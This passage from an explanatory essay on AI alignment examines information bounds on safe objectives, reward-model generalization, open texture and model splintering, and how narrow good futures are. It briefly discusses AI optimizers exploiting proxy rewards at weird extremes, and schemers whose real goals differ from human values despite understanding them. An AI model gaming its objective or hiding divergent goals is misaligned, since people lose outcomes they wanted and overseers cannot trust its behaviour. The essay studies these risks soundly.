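- $D$ is the KL divergence, here between two biased coins: $D(v \,\|\, q) = v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}$. It grows as the threshold rises above the baseline.

The threshold can be anywhere between the baseline and what Marklund and colleagues call the contemporary value, which is the best a policy can do when it reflects no information about the environment or what people want. They illustrate the two ends of this range with a humanoid robot. Controlled by an untrained network, the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly generated objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

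An example explains the factor $1/p$. Suppose each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable. This is like sorting all the outcomes at random into a million boxes and then opening one at random. The agent can reach only the outcomes in the open box. The designer wrote the proxy before knowing which box would open, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in a large enough share of the boxes. If the rewards in one box give no information about those in another, the proxy needs separate information for each box, averaging at least $D$ bits. Marklund and colleagues describe this as a contingency plan that has to list roughly $1/p$ safe outcomes.

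With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, $D$ is about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the total is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

| Attainability | Baseline | Bits required | As a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.001 | 4 | half a byte |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 4,000 | 500 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 4 million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 9 million | 1.1 megabytes |
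| 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 4 trillion | 0.5 terabytes |

Attainability matters far more than the baseline, which enters only through a logarithm. These figures are minimums, and a proxy with enough bits can still lead to disaster if they are the wrong ones.

### What the theorem assumes about values

The theorem treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent draws. Under this assumption, knowing that one future is very good would not help us judge a future that differs from it by one grain of sand, and neither would any rule about what people want.

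The thousand-feature example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose each feature has ten settings, one of which is unacceptable. Telling the AI which setting to avoid takes about 3.3 bits per feature, or 3,300 bits in all. The AI can then judge every outcome and needs no contingency plan. If the acceptable outcomes made up the same share but followed no pattern, the designer would have to identify them one by one among $10^{1000}$ possibilities, which would take about $10^{956}$ bits.

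Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their second theorem partly relaxes the assumption. It groups outcomes into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. The bound has the same form, except that $p$ is now the chance of attaining some outcome in a cluster. They argue that this relaxation may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. For example, if the cook has no leeks, leek soup is unattainable with or without extra pepper.

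Clustering would help if the outcomes in a cluster were attainable independently of one another. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, a cluster of a thousand has about a one in a thousand chance of containing an attainable one, which would cut the requirement from 4 million bits to 4,000. But the agent still couldn't apply what it learned from one cluster to another, whereas a rule like "people need breathable air" applies to all of them. The paper leaves such generalization to future work.

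Both theorems also assume that knowing which outcomes are attainable reveals nothing about the true reward. But a real environment contains the people whose values are at issue, along with their diaries, laws and shopping lists, all of which can provide information about that reward. Marklund and colleagues list learning from the environment as one possible remedy. The designer could also give feedback while the agent acts, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues' bound applies to an objective the designer fixes in advance and never revises.

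### What greater capability does to the bound

In this formula, a more powerful agent can need less information about human values. Attainability is the chance of success under the best available policy, so adding policies can raise it but never lower it. If it rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the requirement falls from 4 million bits to 4,000. An agent that could bring about any outcome on request would not need to be given a second choice.

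Capability could raise the requirement only by lowering the baseline, and adding policies doesn't lower it. Under the theorem's assumptions, an unrelated objective does no better or worse than picking an outcome without regard to its value, so the baseline depends only on how the rewards of possible outcomes are distributed. The baseline would fall if capability introduced new kinds of outcomes that were worse than the old ones, but assuming this is close to assuming premise 2, so the theorem can't be evidence for that premise. The baseline would also have to drop from 0.001 to about $10^{-2400}$ to cancel the thousandfold rise in attainability.

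Powerful agents act over longer periods, which makes any complete history of the world less attainable. This requires an objective to specify more about human values only if the details that distinguish one long history from another matter to people.

The theorem's warning concerns the agent's knowledge. In the model, a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment can achieve the contemporary value, while an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a proxy with too few bits falls below the safety threshold. This supports premise 3, about how agents select, more than premise 2. The paper also proves that limiting the agent enough can yield better results than the contemporary value.

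### Whether the cost is prohibitive

Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe objective would need a prohibitive amount of information. In their example, a coding agent runs software for a business, and an outcome is the whole future stream of requests, data and logs. Writing down one such stream might take terabytes. A contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of them, which would take millions or billions of terabytes.

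The half-megabyte in the worked example is far less than the terabytes of data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. At four bytes per token (a fragment of a word), a corpus of 30 trillion tokens comes to about $10^{15}$ bits. The theorem would require that many bits if attainability were about one in 250 trillion.

The paper reaches its larger figure partly by counting the information needed to fully describe every outcome on the list. But its theorem requires only the information needed to make the outcome safe, and that amount depends on how rare safe outcomes are. With a threshold of 0.5, the divergence would reach a terabyte only if the baseline were one divided by a number with nearly five trillion digits. Counting every conceivable stream of data might give a figure like that, since almost all of them are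 meaningless static. But a real log differs from static mostly because of facts about software and electricity, which an agent can learn without knowing what anyone values.

Attainability could still be so low that an objective would need more information about human values than people can practically supply. Nobody has measured attainability for outcomes grouped by the differences people care about, so the theorem doesn't settle whether people can supply enough.

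### The comparison with faces

Machine learning offers some evidence that systems can learn this much information. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares human values to human faces. Leaving out the nose would ruin a face, much as leaving out boredom ruins the future in Yudkowsky's example, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Almost none of the faces on a website of machine-generated portraits were blatantly misshapen, though Grace once saw one made of neon green goo.

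A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Grace thinks a system that learns from many examples will make smaller mistakes. Those may be tolerable, since people's values already differ, and one person might reach different conclusions on different occasions after long reflection. Grace also asks what disastrous values could be close enough to ours to survive a lot of training, and whether they would involve a slightly different concept of justice or a little too much weight on satisfaction compared with joy. In the earlier quarter-circle frontier example, people lost a fifth of the possible value because two goods were weighed wrongly, which is a large loss but not a catastrophe.

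The main objection to the comparison is that an image generator produces typical faces, while an optimizer searches for the highest score. When researchers adjust an image to maximize a recognition network's response, they often get noise and strange repeating patterns. So a network can be good at recognising ordinary cats even if the image it rates most cat-like doesn't look like a cat.

We can measure the difference in bits of selection. Choosing the best of $n$ options applies at most $\log_2 n$ bits. If a generator produces one monstrous face in 10,000, someone browsing at random will rarely see it. But if the score happens to favour monstrous faces, choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 faces will probably select one, and that takes only about 13 bits. The website's record is good evidence about what people will see when browsing, but much weaker evidence about what a search over trillions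 of options would select.

An AI could avoid this problem by sticking to typical human choices, but then it would do only what people already do. Marklund and colleagues note that much of the appeal of superintelligence is that a designer could reward it for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

Defenders of the comparison reply that image networks may fail at extremes because they learn from still pictures, and that a system that could also touch things and move around them might learn a concept of a tree much closer to ours. They add that an AI can keep learning about people as its abilities grow. Developers don't have to create the worst case, in which they freeze a learned score and then greatly increase the power of whatever maximizes it.

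People also disagree about what counts as a "small" mistake. Two outcomes that a network represents as nearly identical could be very different to the people living in them. Anyone can check a generated face by looking at it, but nobody has an equally easy way to check a representation of human values. The representation could be right even if nobody can show that it is, though most people would want that shown before relying on it.

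Finally, an AI can know what people value without pursuing it, as in the smiles example. The bits in Marklund and colleagues' theorem are those in the agent's objective, so knowledge held elsewhere doesn't count. Grace recognises a version of this problem in schemers, whose real values could be almost anything, no matter how accurately they understand ours.

### Whether pretraining pays the cost

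If a pretrained model already has a good concept of what people value, its designers may only need to make that concept the model's goal, and choosing one concept from a billion takes about 30 bits.

There is some evidence that adapting a pretrained model to a task takes little added information. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest programs that would make pretrained language models good at a task. They counted the code plus any examples or model adjustments stored in it, but not the model or the standard software libraries. On grade-school maths problems, the models they tested started at less than 30 percent accuracy. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, brought the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72 percent. With 1.2 million bits it reached 78 percent, and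 much longer programs barely improved on that.

These are the shortest programs the researchers found, so shorter ones may exist. The length needed varied widely. After pretraining alone, SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed a program of about six gigabytes to reach its best maths score. After further training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, though that training had included examples from the same maths dataset. The experiments also covered translation and following instructions, but not values. A computer can check the answers to maths problems, so the researchers could tell whether a program had worked.

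Other work gives minimum costs for alignment in general. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, modelled it as a process in which agents exchange messages until they roughly agree. The version published in 2026, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, includes a lower bound on the communication this takes. For $N$ agents, including people, who have to agree on $M$ objectives to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the worst case requires at least on the order of

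$$M N^2 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits. More computing power or better reasoning can't reduce this.

Agreement takes little communication when the numbers are moderate. Ignoring the constant factor, which such results leave open, one person and one AI who had to agree on a thousand objectives to within 1 percent would need about 27,000 bits, or three kilobytes. The communication becomes impractical when $M$ is enormous, as it would be if every state of the world needed its own objective. Nayebi also derives bounds that grow with the number of distinguishable states. For agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling, the work required can be exponential in that number if they must get rare cases right. Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with all human values is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of them.

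One reply is that human values could be vast and complicated yet almost entirely deducible from pretraining data, so that a short pointer would be enough afterwards. The pointer is short only because pretraining has already narrowed down the possibilities, so the bits supplied in pretraining still count toward the bound. But developers already train on around $10^{15}$ bits of text for other reasons, so getting the information about values contained in that text takes almost no extra effort. The bounds that grow with the number of states are harder to meet this way, because no corpus covers every rare case. As with Marklund and colleagues' theorem, much depends on whether a few general patterns settle most of those cases.

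Even a short pointer has to pick out the right concept. A pretrained model presumably has one concept of what is good for people and another of what people will rate highly, and developers often train it further on people's ratings. Those ratings favour the wrong concept when an answer fools the rater, and favour neither when the two concepts agree. Specifying the right concept might take only a single bit of information, but the developers would have to get it from somewhere else, such as raters with more time and better means to check the answers.

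## Options that human judgment never classified

Even careful raters can judge only what they are shown, and most of the futures that a powerful AI could reach have never been shown to anyone. According to Premise 4, people think the acceptable region is large because they survey only the futures they can imagine.

Suppose people have imagined 1,000 futures, accepted 600 and rejected 400, while an AI could reach a billion, including those 1,000. If every future that nobody imagined is unacceptable, the acceptable share is 600 in a billion, or 0.00006 percent. If all of them are acceptable, only the 400 rejected futures are unacceptable, and the share is 99.99996 percent. People's judgments of the 1,000 futures are consistent with both figures and any share in between.

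Pollsters learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand, but they pick the thousand at random. If the imagined futures were a random sample, the true share would almost certainly be within five points of 60 percent, whether the AI could reach a billion futures or a trillion. But imagination isn't a random draw. Suppose people are $r$ times as likely to imagine any given acceptable future as any given unacceptable one. The odds in the sample are 600 to 400, or 1.5, which overstates the true odds by a factor of $r$. The true share is then about

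$$\frac{1.5}{1.5 + r}$$

| How much likelier people are to imagine an acceptable future ($r$) | True acceptable share |
|---|---|
| one tenth as likely | 94% |
| equally likely | 60% |
| 10 times | 13% |
| 100 times | 1.5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.15% |

To infer that most futures are fine because most of the ones we can picture are fine, we must assume that $r$ is about 1 or lower. To conclude that acceptable futures are rare, we must assume that $r$ is large. The verdicts support neither assumption. The lack of a verdict also doesn't count against an option. Nobody in 1700 had judged general anaesthesia, and most people facing surgery today would insist on it.

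### Why imagination is a biased sample

Arbital suggests, with its example of the stuck jar and the dynamite, that people never generate the plans they would hate, which implies a large $r$. Other habits lower $r$. For example, novelists and journalists dwell on disasters because a story in which everything goes well is dull. Nobody has measured $r$, and it probably differs between a novelist and an engineer describing a new product.

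*Missing the weird alternative* also suggests that people overlook plans that break the usual patterns of experience, whether or not they would like those plans. Most problems don't have solutions made of tiny molecular machines, so people don't look for such solutions. This habit hides strange good futures as well as strange bad ones, so it needn't change $r$. But if the highest scores tend to lie at weird extremes, as Yudkowsky expects, people will overlook the options that an optimizer is most likely to choose.

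Another possibility is that people picture an AI as pursuing its goal like a hobby. A hobbyist who likes smiles would produce some by cheering people up, and then do something else. In support, Arbital observes that people who miss the weird option seem not to have searched for it at all, rather than to have searched and failed.

Overlooking the option doesn't fully explain the mistake, because Arbital reports that people often resist even after someone points the option out. It compares them to an employee who wants a raise, tells the boss that it would help the project, and has no interest in finding cheaper ways to help. Similarly, someone who wants an AI to make people happy may argue that happiness is the best source of smiles, and treat the tiny smiling shapes as an argument for the other side. Praising something can also create resistance. A person who loves apple pie may hear "a universe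 of nothing but apple pie would be worthless" as an insult to apple pie.

Arbital calls all this psychologizing and refers readers who don't yet accept the danger to the argument itself, since explaining why people make a mistake doesn't show that they made one. Some people also resisted because they had good objections.

The entry lists two goals that people formally proposed. One is to train an AI on pictures of smiling faces, an idea proposed by J. Storrs Hall in *Beyond AI* and by an unnamed author who has since dropped it. The other is Schmidhuber's compression goal, which Yudkowsky answered with the encrypted streams.

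The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the conference that Schmidhuber's talk was titled "Compression Progress: The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity, Creativity, Art, Science, Music, Humor". All six plausibly involve discovering a pattern, but the list includes only good outcomes that people had already imagined. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes a drive toward regular, non-random data whose regularity the observer didn't yet know, and Yudkowsky's encrypted streams also fit that description. A gigabyte of encrypted zeros looks random, so the machine needs about eight billion bits to store it. Once it has the key, it can replace the file with the key and a short program, which saves nearly all of those bits. Few scientific discoveries would save as much, and none would repeat the saving every minute, as a stream with a new key each minute would.

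Schmidhuber's published position is more careful than Arbital's one-line version, "just program AIs to maximize their gains". In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), the agent's goal is to collect external rewards, and it studies the world when those are rare because the knowledge may help later. Such an agent would have a reason to stop playing with keys. The idea is still used as a guide to what a machine should study. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) use it to predict which tasks or data will allow further progress.

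### Four ways to lack a verdict

Suppose parents tell a household robot to make sure the baby's crying doesn't wake anyone, and the robot moves the cot to the garden shed. Any parent would have rejected the shed immediately if someone had mentioned it, but nobody had thought of it.

In the 1930s, manufacturers began cooling refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither poisonous nor flammable. Customers surveyed at the time would have confidently approved of the change. They cared about sunburn and cancer as much as anyone, but they didn't know that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Chemists only worked that out in 1974.

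For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, and usually raised it. Medicine can now divide those roles among three women. Everyone involved may know all the facts and still be unable to say which woman is the real mother, because the meaning of "mother" was never adapted to such cases.

Finally, an option can change the people who judge it. For example, people might be offered a treatment that removes boredom, together with Yudkowsky's future in which someone replays one superb experience forever. Nearly everyone would reject that life before the treatment and be delighted with it afterwards. Both judgments would be sincere, and it isn't obvious which should count. We can't reject every such option, because learning to read also changes what people value, and very few readers would want to undo it.

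Real options can combine these problems. If an AI could scan a brain and run a copy of it, people might not know whether the copy was conscious and might have no settled view on whether it was the same person as the original. The copies might also soon outnumber them in any vote.

In the shed and coolant cases, a verdict exists for people to discover, so the acceptable share has a definite value even if nobody knows it. In the motherhood case, the share may have no definite value until people decide, and each admissible way of making the concept precise (a sharpening) could give a different value.

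### When concepts run out

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann named the motherhood problem *open texture*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined checking that there is a cat next door, and then watching the animal grow to a gigantic size or come back from the dead. The way people have used the word "cat" does not settle whether the animal is still one.

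Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people who need a sharper word can agree that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. They can't write a rule in advance for a gap that nobody has noticed.

Waismann asked what we would call a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers would object that science decides such cases. As Shapiro and Roberts mention, people now define gold by its atomic number, so we could settle the question by counting the substance's protons. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes the related objection that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. If science does decide such cases, then in the gold example, as in the coolant one, people merely lack a fact.

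Shapiro and Roberts answer that how people classify things depends on what they are doing. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, and biologists group them with oranges. A word like "happiness" or "freedom" seems to depend on people's purposes at least as much as "tomato" does, and no laboratory test would tell us whether someone without a continuous memory could be happy. So even if "gold" has no open texture, the concepts an AI would need to judge futures probably have it.

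The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the idea in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), with a rule that forbids vehicles in the park. The rule plainly covers a motor-car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule had chosen quiet over traffic. They had never chosen between quiet and a child's enjoyment of a toy, so studying what they decided cannot settle the question.

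Hart traced the problem to two human handicaps, ignorance of fact and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The first leads to the second, because people don't settle what they want in situations they haven't foreseen. A superintelligent AI might know every fact about the park, the toy and the child, but it still couldn't discover a choice that the rule-makers never made.

Some rules do work in advance. Hart's example is the rule against killing, since very few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life, and lawyers can list the exceptions, such as self-defence, fairly simply. Survival is similarly easy to use as a standard, because it will be clear in most futures whether humanity is still alive, although copied brains would make it less clear. Flourishing is harder to judge, and people could dispute it in almost any strange future.

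Fuller, a Harvard law professor, doubted that even the motor-car was a safe case. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) recounts the example he put to Hart, a Second World War military truck that stands on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) says Fuller meant it to show that the language of a rule can never decide a case by itself. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, so a machine that enforced the rule by dictionary would tow it away. But people find the truck easy to judge, since hardly anyone thinks the rule was about memorials. As with the cot in the shed, the instruction left out a case that people judge quickly.

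*Model splintering* is a version of the problem that applies directly to machines. The term comes from AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong and describes what happens when a person or an AI adopts a more detailed picture of the world and a goal stated in the old terms no longer has one clear translation. Suppose a factory robot has learned to sort two kinds of object, one blue, furred, egg-shaped, glowing and full of vanadium, the other red, smooth, cubic, dark and full of palladium. The robot then meets a hybrid from Armstrong's slides in *"Generalised" models*, a red, dark, furred egg with vanadium inside. Its colour and lack of glow match the second kind, while its fur, shape and contents match the first.

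Five features with two settings each allow 32 kinds of object, and the robot has seen two. A rule that sorts those two correctly can sort each of the other 30 either way, so $2^{30}$ rules, about a billion, fit everything the robot has learned. Nearly all of them are silly, but "go by colour" and "go by contents" are both sensible, and they sort the hybrid differently. More detail doesn't always cause this problem. If the robot learned that some of the red cubes were slightly purple, every sensible rule would still sort them the same way.

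Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. Being a loyal Croatian and being a loyal Yugoslav rarely required different things until Croatia declared independence in 1991. A complete record of what this person wanted in 1985 might not show which loyalty was stronger, because nothing had yet made them choose.

### What a learned proxy does with such options

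The Croatian could at least say "I don't know", but a reward model usually returns a number for any input in the right format, including inputs unlike anything in its training data.

Suppose a proxy learns how people like their baths from three ratings: 2 for water at 20 degrees, 5 at 30 degrees and 8 at 40 degrees. Here are three rules that match those ratings exactly, with the score each gives a bath at 90 degrees.

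| Rule, with $T$ for temperature | Score at 90 degrees |
|---|---|
| Straight line: $0.3T - 4$ | 23 |
| Copy the nearest rating | 8 |
| Curve: $0.3T - 4 - 0.001(T-20)(T-30)(T-40)$ | −187 |

No human judgment distinguishes among these rules, so the way the proxy generalizes determines the score. An agent that maximized the score given by the straight line would scald the bather.

Real networks that perform similarly on data like their training data can also differ much more on other data. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared two designs of critic, a network that estimates how well a language model's reasoning is going. It tested them on maths problems like those used in training, on easier and harder maths, and on science questions. On the familiar problems, the generative critic's average squared error was only modestly lower than the conventional critic's. On AIME24, a set of harder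 competition problems, it was less than half as large. However, these critics predict success at solving problems, not what people prefer.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports other researchers' experiments on a reward model. The model judged answers correctly 72.3 percent of the time when the prompts and answers resembled its training data. Its accuracy fell to 65.69 percent when the researchers replaced certain words in the answers with random ones, and to 70.29 percent when they translated the prompts into other languages. If the model was choosing between two answers, as such tests usually require, guessing would score 50 percent, so the random words removed about 30 percent of its advantage over guessing and translation removed about 9 percent.

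A reward model's accuracy doesn't always fall on examples from a new source. *SoliReward* (2025) tested a reward model for generated video on a task about physics and deformation. The model scored 78.48 percent on examples held back from its training dataset and 80.08 percent on examples from a different source. People's preferences seem to have patterns that a network can apply to new material, as the optimists' argument requires.

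A model trained to score behavior can give scores that have no clear basis. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trained a model to judge a robot's progress on a task from camera images. Rewording the instructions lowered the share of pairs it ranked correctly by only 0.002. But when the robot moved at random, the model still gave a dense stream of scores, even though the true reward was almost always zero.

The researchers could measure these errors because they had correct answers to compare against. Such tests therefore cover options like the shed, which people can readily judge once they see them. Nobody can compute a reward model's accuracy on motherhood divided among three women, yet the model's score would look as definite as any other. The tests also report averages, which can look good even if the model badly overrates one option, and an optimizer could select that option.

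### Filling the gap

One proposal is to go by what people *would* conclude if they knew all the facts, heard the best arguments and had unlimited time to think. This resolves the shed case, and also the coolant case, since ideal judges would know about the ozone layer. Motherhood is harder because, as Grace noted about values generally, the same person might reach different conclusions on different occasions after long reflection. If the conclusion depends on which argument people hear first, whoever arranges the arguments is making the decision. The boredom treatment is even harder, because long deliberation also changes people, and someone has to decide which changes are learning and which are damage.

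Nobody can carry out such a deliberation, so an AI would have to predict its outcome. That prediction would also be a learned proxy, and its training data couldn't include any examples of ideal reflection.

A second approach is to extend existing concepts cautiously, which is the aim of Armstrong's slides on automating the extension of moral categories. A cautious AI could keep every sensible reading of a goal, score each option on all of them, and choose the option whose lowest score is highest. Here are two ways to make people happy, scored on three readings of "happy".

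| Option | Pleasure | Satisfaction with life | Contact with reality | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter working week | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Permanent bliss drug | 20 | 5 | −4 | 7 | −4 |

An AI that maximized the average would choose the drug, and the cautious one chooses the shorter week. But suppose a third option scores 9 on every reading and takes away people's freedom to refuse it, and no reading on the list covers that freedom. The cautious AI would choose the third option. Its list of readings can leave things out, just as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies left out attributes, although a longer list makes this less likely.

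Caution can also preserve a bad concept. One moral idea Armstrong lists is that women should be protected. If a Victorian had given an AI that goal, and the AI had acted only where all respectable interpretations of the time agreed, it might well have kept women out of universities. The interpretations were the problem, and more caution would only have made the AI follow them more closely.

Hart would have had us ask people as cases arise. He thought that fixing the meaning of "vehicle" permanently would settle future cases "in the dark", whereas an official faced with the toy car could weigh the noise against the fun. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, reads this as mainly an argument about good policy, not a claim that language leaves judges no alternative. On this view, the open texture of rules is an advantage because it lets people apply them sensibly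 to things the rule-makers never imagined.

This works well for the shed and the toy car but fails for the coolant, because people in the 1930s would have approved it. For the boredom treatment, the answer depends on whether the AI asks before or after. This approach also raises a fairness problem that lawyers know well. Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* points out that if judges make new law in uncertain cases, they fine people under rules that didn't exist when those people acted. An AI that asked only after acting would have a worse version of this problem, since some acts can't be undone.

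An AI can deal with options people have never judged by asking about the one it is about to take, and moving to its next choice if they refuse. This requires far fewer questions than having people judge every option in advance, which would take about 32 years for a billion futures at one a second. Mistaken approvals are a bigger worry than the number of questions. Suppose people always approve acceptable proposals and wrongly approve 1 percent of unacceptable ones. If 60 percent of the AI's proposals are acceptable, the first one they approve is acceptable more than 99 percent of the time. If only one proposal in a thousand is acceptable, that figure drops to about 9 percent, because people reject about 90 proposals on average before approving one, and each unacceptable proposal is another chance for a mistake. Asking is therefore an excellent check on an AI whose proposals are mostly acceptable,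 but it does little to make up for an AI whose proposals rarely are.

The strictest answer is to forbid whatever people haven't classified. In the opening example, this would leave the AI 600 futures out of a billion. People lose little if survival is enough for them and the 600 include some safe futures. But if they want a near-best future, it may well be among the 999,999,000 unclassified futures they have forbidden.

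A ban on unclassified options is also hard to state. Even an ordinary dinner is new if we describe it in enough detail, so a literal ban would forbid it. To make the ban usable, someone has to say which differences matter, and that is a large part of the classification people were trying to avoid. Applied sensibly, the ban would have kept chlorofluorocarbons out of refrigerators until someone had studied the upper atmosphere, but it would also have kept out every other new coolant, and many families would have gone on eating spoiled food in the meantime.

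### How contracts manage

People already live with instructions that don't cover everything. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what each side must do in every situation, and practically all contracts are incomplete. For example, a couple might hire a caterer for their wedding with a contract that covers the menu, date and price, but not what happens if a storm floods the marquee. A reasonable caterer would move the food to the village hall, as caterers normally would. If the two sides disagree, a court can ask what is customary in the trade, what the contract was for, and what they would probably have agreed to if they had thought about storms.

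The same happens with laws. In a passage that Bix quotes, Waismann wrote that every legal system has gaps, which people usually notice and fill only when particular events expose them. He thought no system of laws could settle every imaginable conflict. Hart described two techniques for areas where the details vary too much for a precise rule. A legislature can require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and let a specialist agency work out what that means. Or the law can require "reasonable care" and leave people to judge what that is, subject to correction by a court.

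The comparison is encouraging where knowledge is concerned, because a language model was trained on a great deal of text about weddings, storms and what caterers do, and could probably fill the gap in the contract as well as most judges. An AI that treated its instructions as a caterer treats a contract would not need people to have judged every possible future.

However, these arrangements rely on the parties not searching too hard for gaps. The caterer doesn't examine ten million readings of "feed the guests" to find the cheapest. Gaps become a serious problem when people do search that way. Some companies do it with tax law, and legislatures struggle to close gaps as fast as the companies' lawyers find new ones. An AI that maximizes a proxy would be more like the tax lawyers, but with far more time to search. Courts also deal mostly with harm that money can repair, and they can enforce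 their reading of a contract because the state is stronger than the caterer. People might not have that advantage over a very capable AI.

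## How the definition of acceptable changes the size of the target

When a storm floods the marquee and the caterer serves dinner in the village hall, one spouse may call the wedding a success because everyone ate, while the other may call it a failure because they had spent a year planning something else. They agree about what happened but judge it by different standards.

Suppose an AI can reach 1,000 futures. Humans survive in 500 of them, live decently in 100, and come close to the best possible future in one. If we count futures equally, the acceptable share is 50 percent, 10 percent or 0.1 percent, depending on which of these outcomes we require. A claim that the target is tiny is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both what counts as acceptable and how futures are weighted.

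Stricter standards usually only remove futures from the acceptable region, but they can also add some. For example, a future in which equally valuable beings had replaced humans might count as near-best, though it would fail the survival standard.

### The case that near-best futures are rare

The philosopher MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, an essay series for the research group Forethought, that near-best futures are a narrow target. He wrote the two most relevant essays with Fin Moorhouse. They value extinction at 0 and the "best feasible future" at 1. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call anything above 0.5 "mostly great" and anything above 0.9 "near-best".

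A wonderful future can score badly on this scale. One example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free to live as they like, with no wars and hardly any suffering. Most of us would be delighted with that. But if the best feasible future is more than twice as good, the common-sense utopia doesn't count as mostly great on this scale.

MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10 percent of the best feasible value. If those figures were exactly 80 and 10 percent, removing every threat to survival would raise expected value by 2 percent of the best feasible value, while making every future in which we survive the best feasible one would raise it by 72 percent. So the same person can think that survival is a fairly easy target and a near-best future a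 very hard one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that the target is narrow assumes that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. Their case therefore supports premise 2 under the near-best standard but leaves premise 3 open.

They expect near-best futures to be rare mainly because a single mistake could cost most of the value, even in a rich world where people get what they want. For example, if people treat digital minds as property, vast numbers of them may be mistreated, but if digital minds get the vote, they may soon outnumber humans and take control. A universe of blissful machines without friendship or knowledge would be superb if only pleasure matters and nearly worthless otherwise. On many such questions, no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

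### Which forms of value make the target narrow

In one of their models, a future's value is the product of its scores on several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Their definitions give the following shares in this model.

| Factors | Value of the best feasible future | Share of futures at least half as good |
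|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.08% |

A future can fall short even if nothing goes badly wrong. If its value is the product of five factors and it scores 0.7 on each, it is worth 0.17, about a quarter of the best feasible value.

The result depends on multiplying the scores and on the range they fall in. If value were the average of the five scores, so that more happiness could make up for less freedom, about 62 percent of futures would be mostly great. If we still multiply the scores but each one falls between 0.8 and 1, about 95 percent are mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a toy model, and support it by noting that someone whose life is going well in every other way can still be miserable because of chronic pain or severe depression. That is a good reason to multiply some factors, but it doesn't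 show how many work this way or how low their scores are likely to be.

The target is also narrow if value keeps rising in proportion to resources, which they call a linear view. They estimate that humanity could ever affect 20 billion galaxies, so on this view a superb civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even filling all the galaxies wouldn't be enough if the best use of matter creates far more value than merely good uses. Their evidence for such large differences is thin. In one survey they cite, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but intensity isn't the same as value.

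On a linear view, greater capability raises the standard for a near-best future. For a civilisation that could never leave the solar system, a utopia around the Sun might be the best feasible future. If its descendants could reach $10^{22}$ stars, the same utopia would be worth about $10^{-22}$ of the best feasible future, although nobody in it would be worse off. The near-best share can therefore fall as capability grows, even if capability adds no bad futures. This can't happen with an absolute standard such as a decent future, because a decent life around one star is still decent if the other galaxies stay empty.

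Value may have a ceiling that even a modest utopia nearly reaches. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this would widen the target only in a special case. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity's contribution changes the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice value still rises almost linearly with what humanity contributes.

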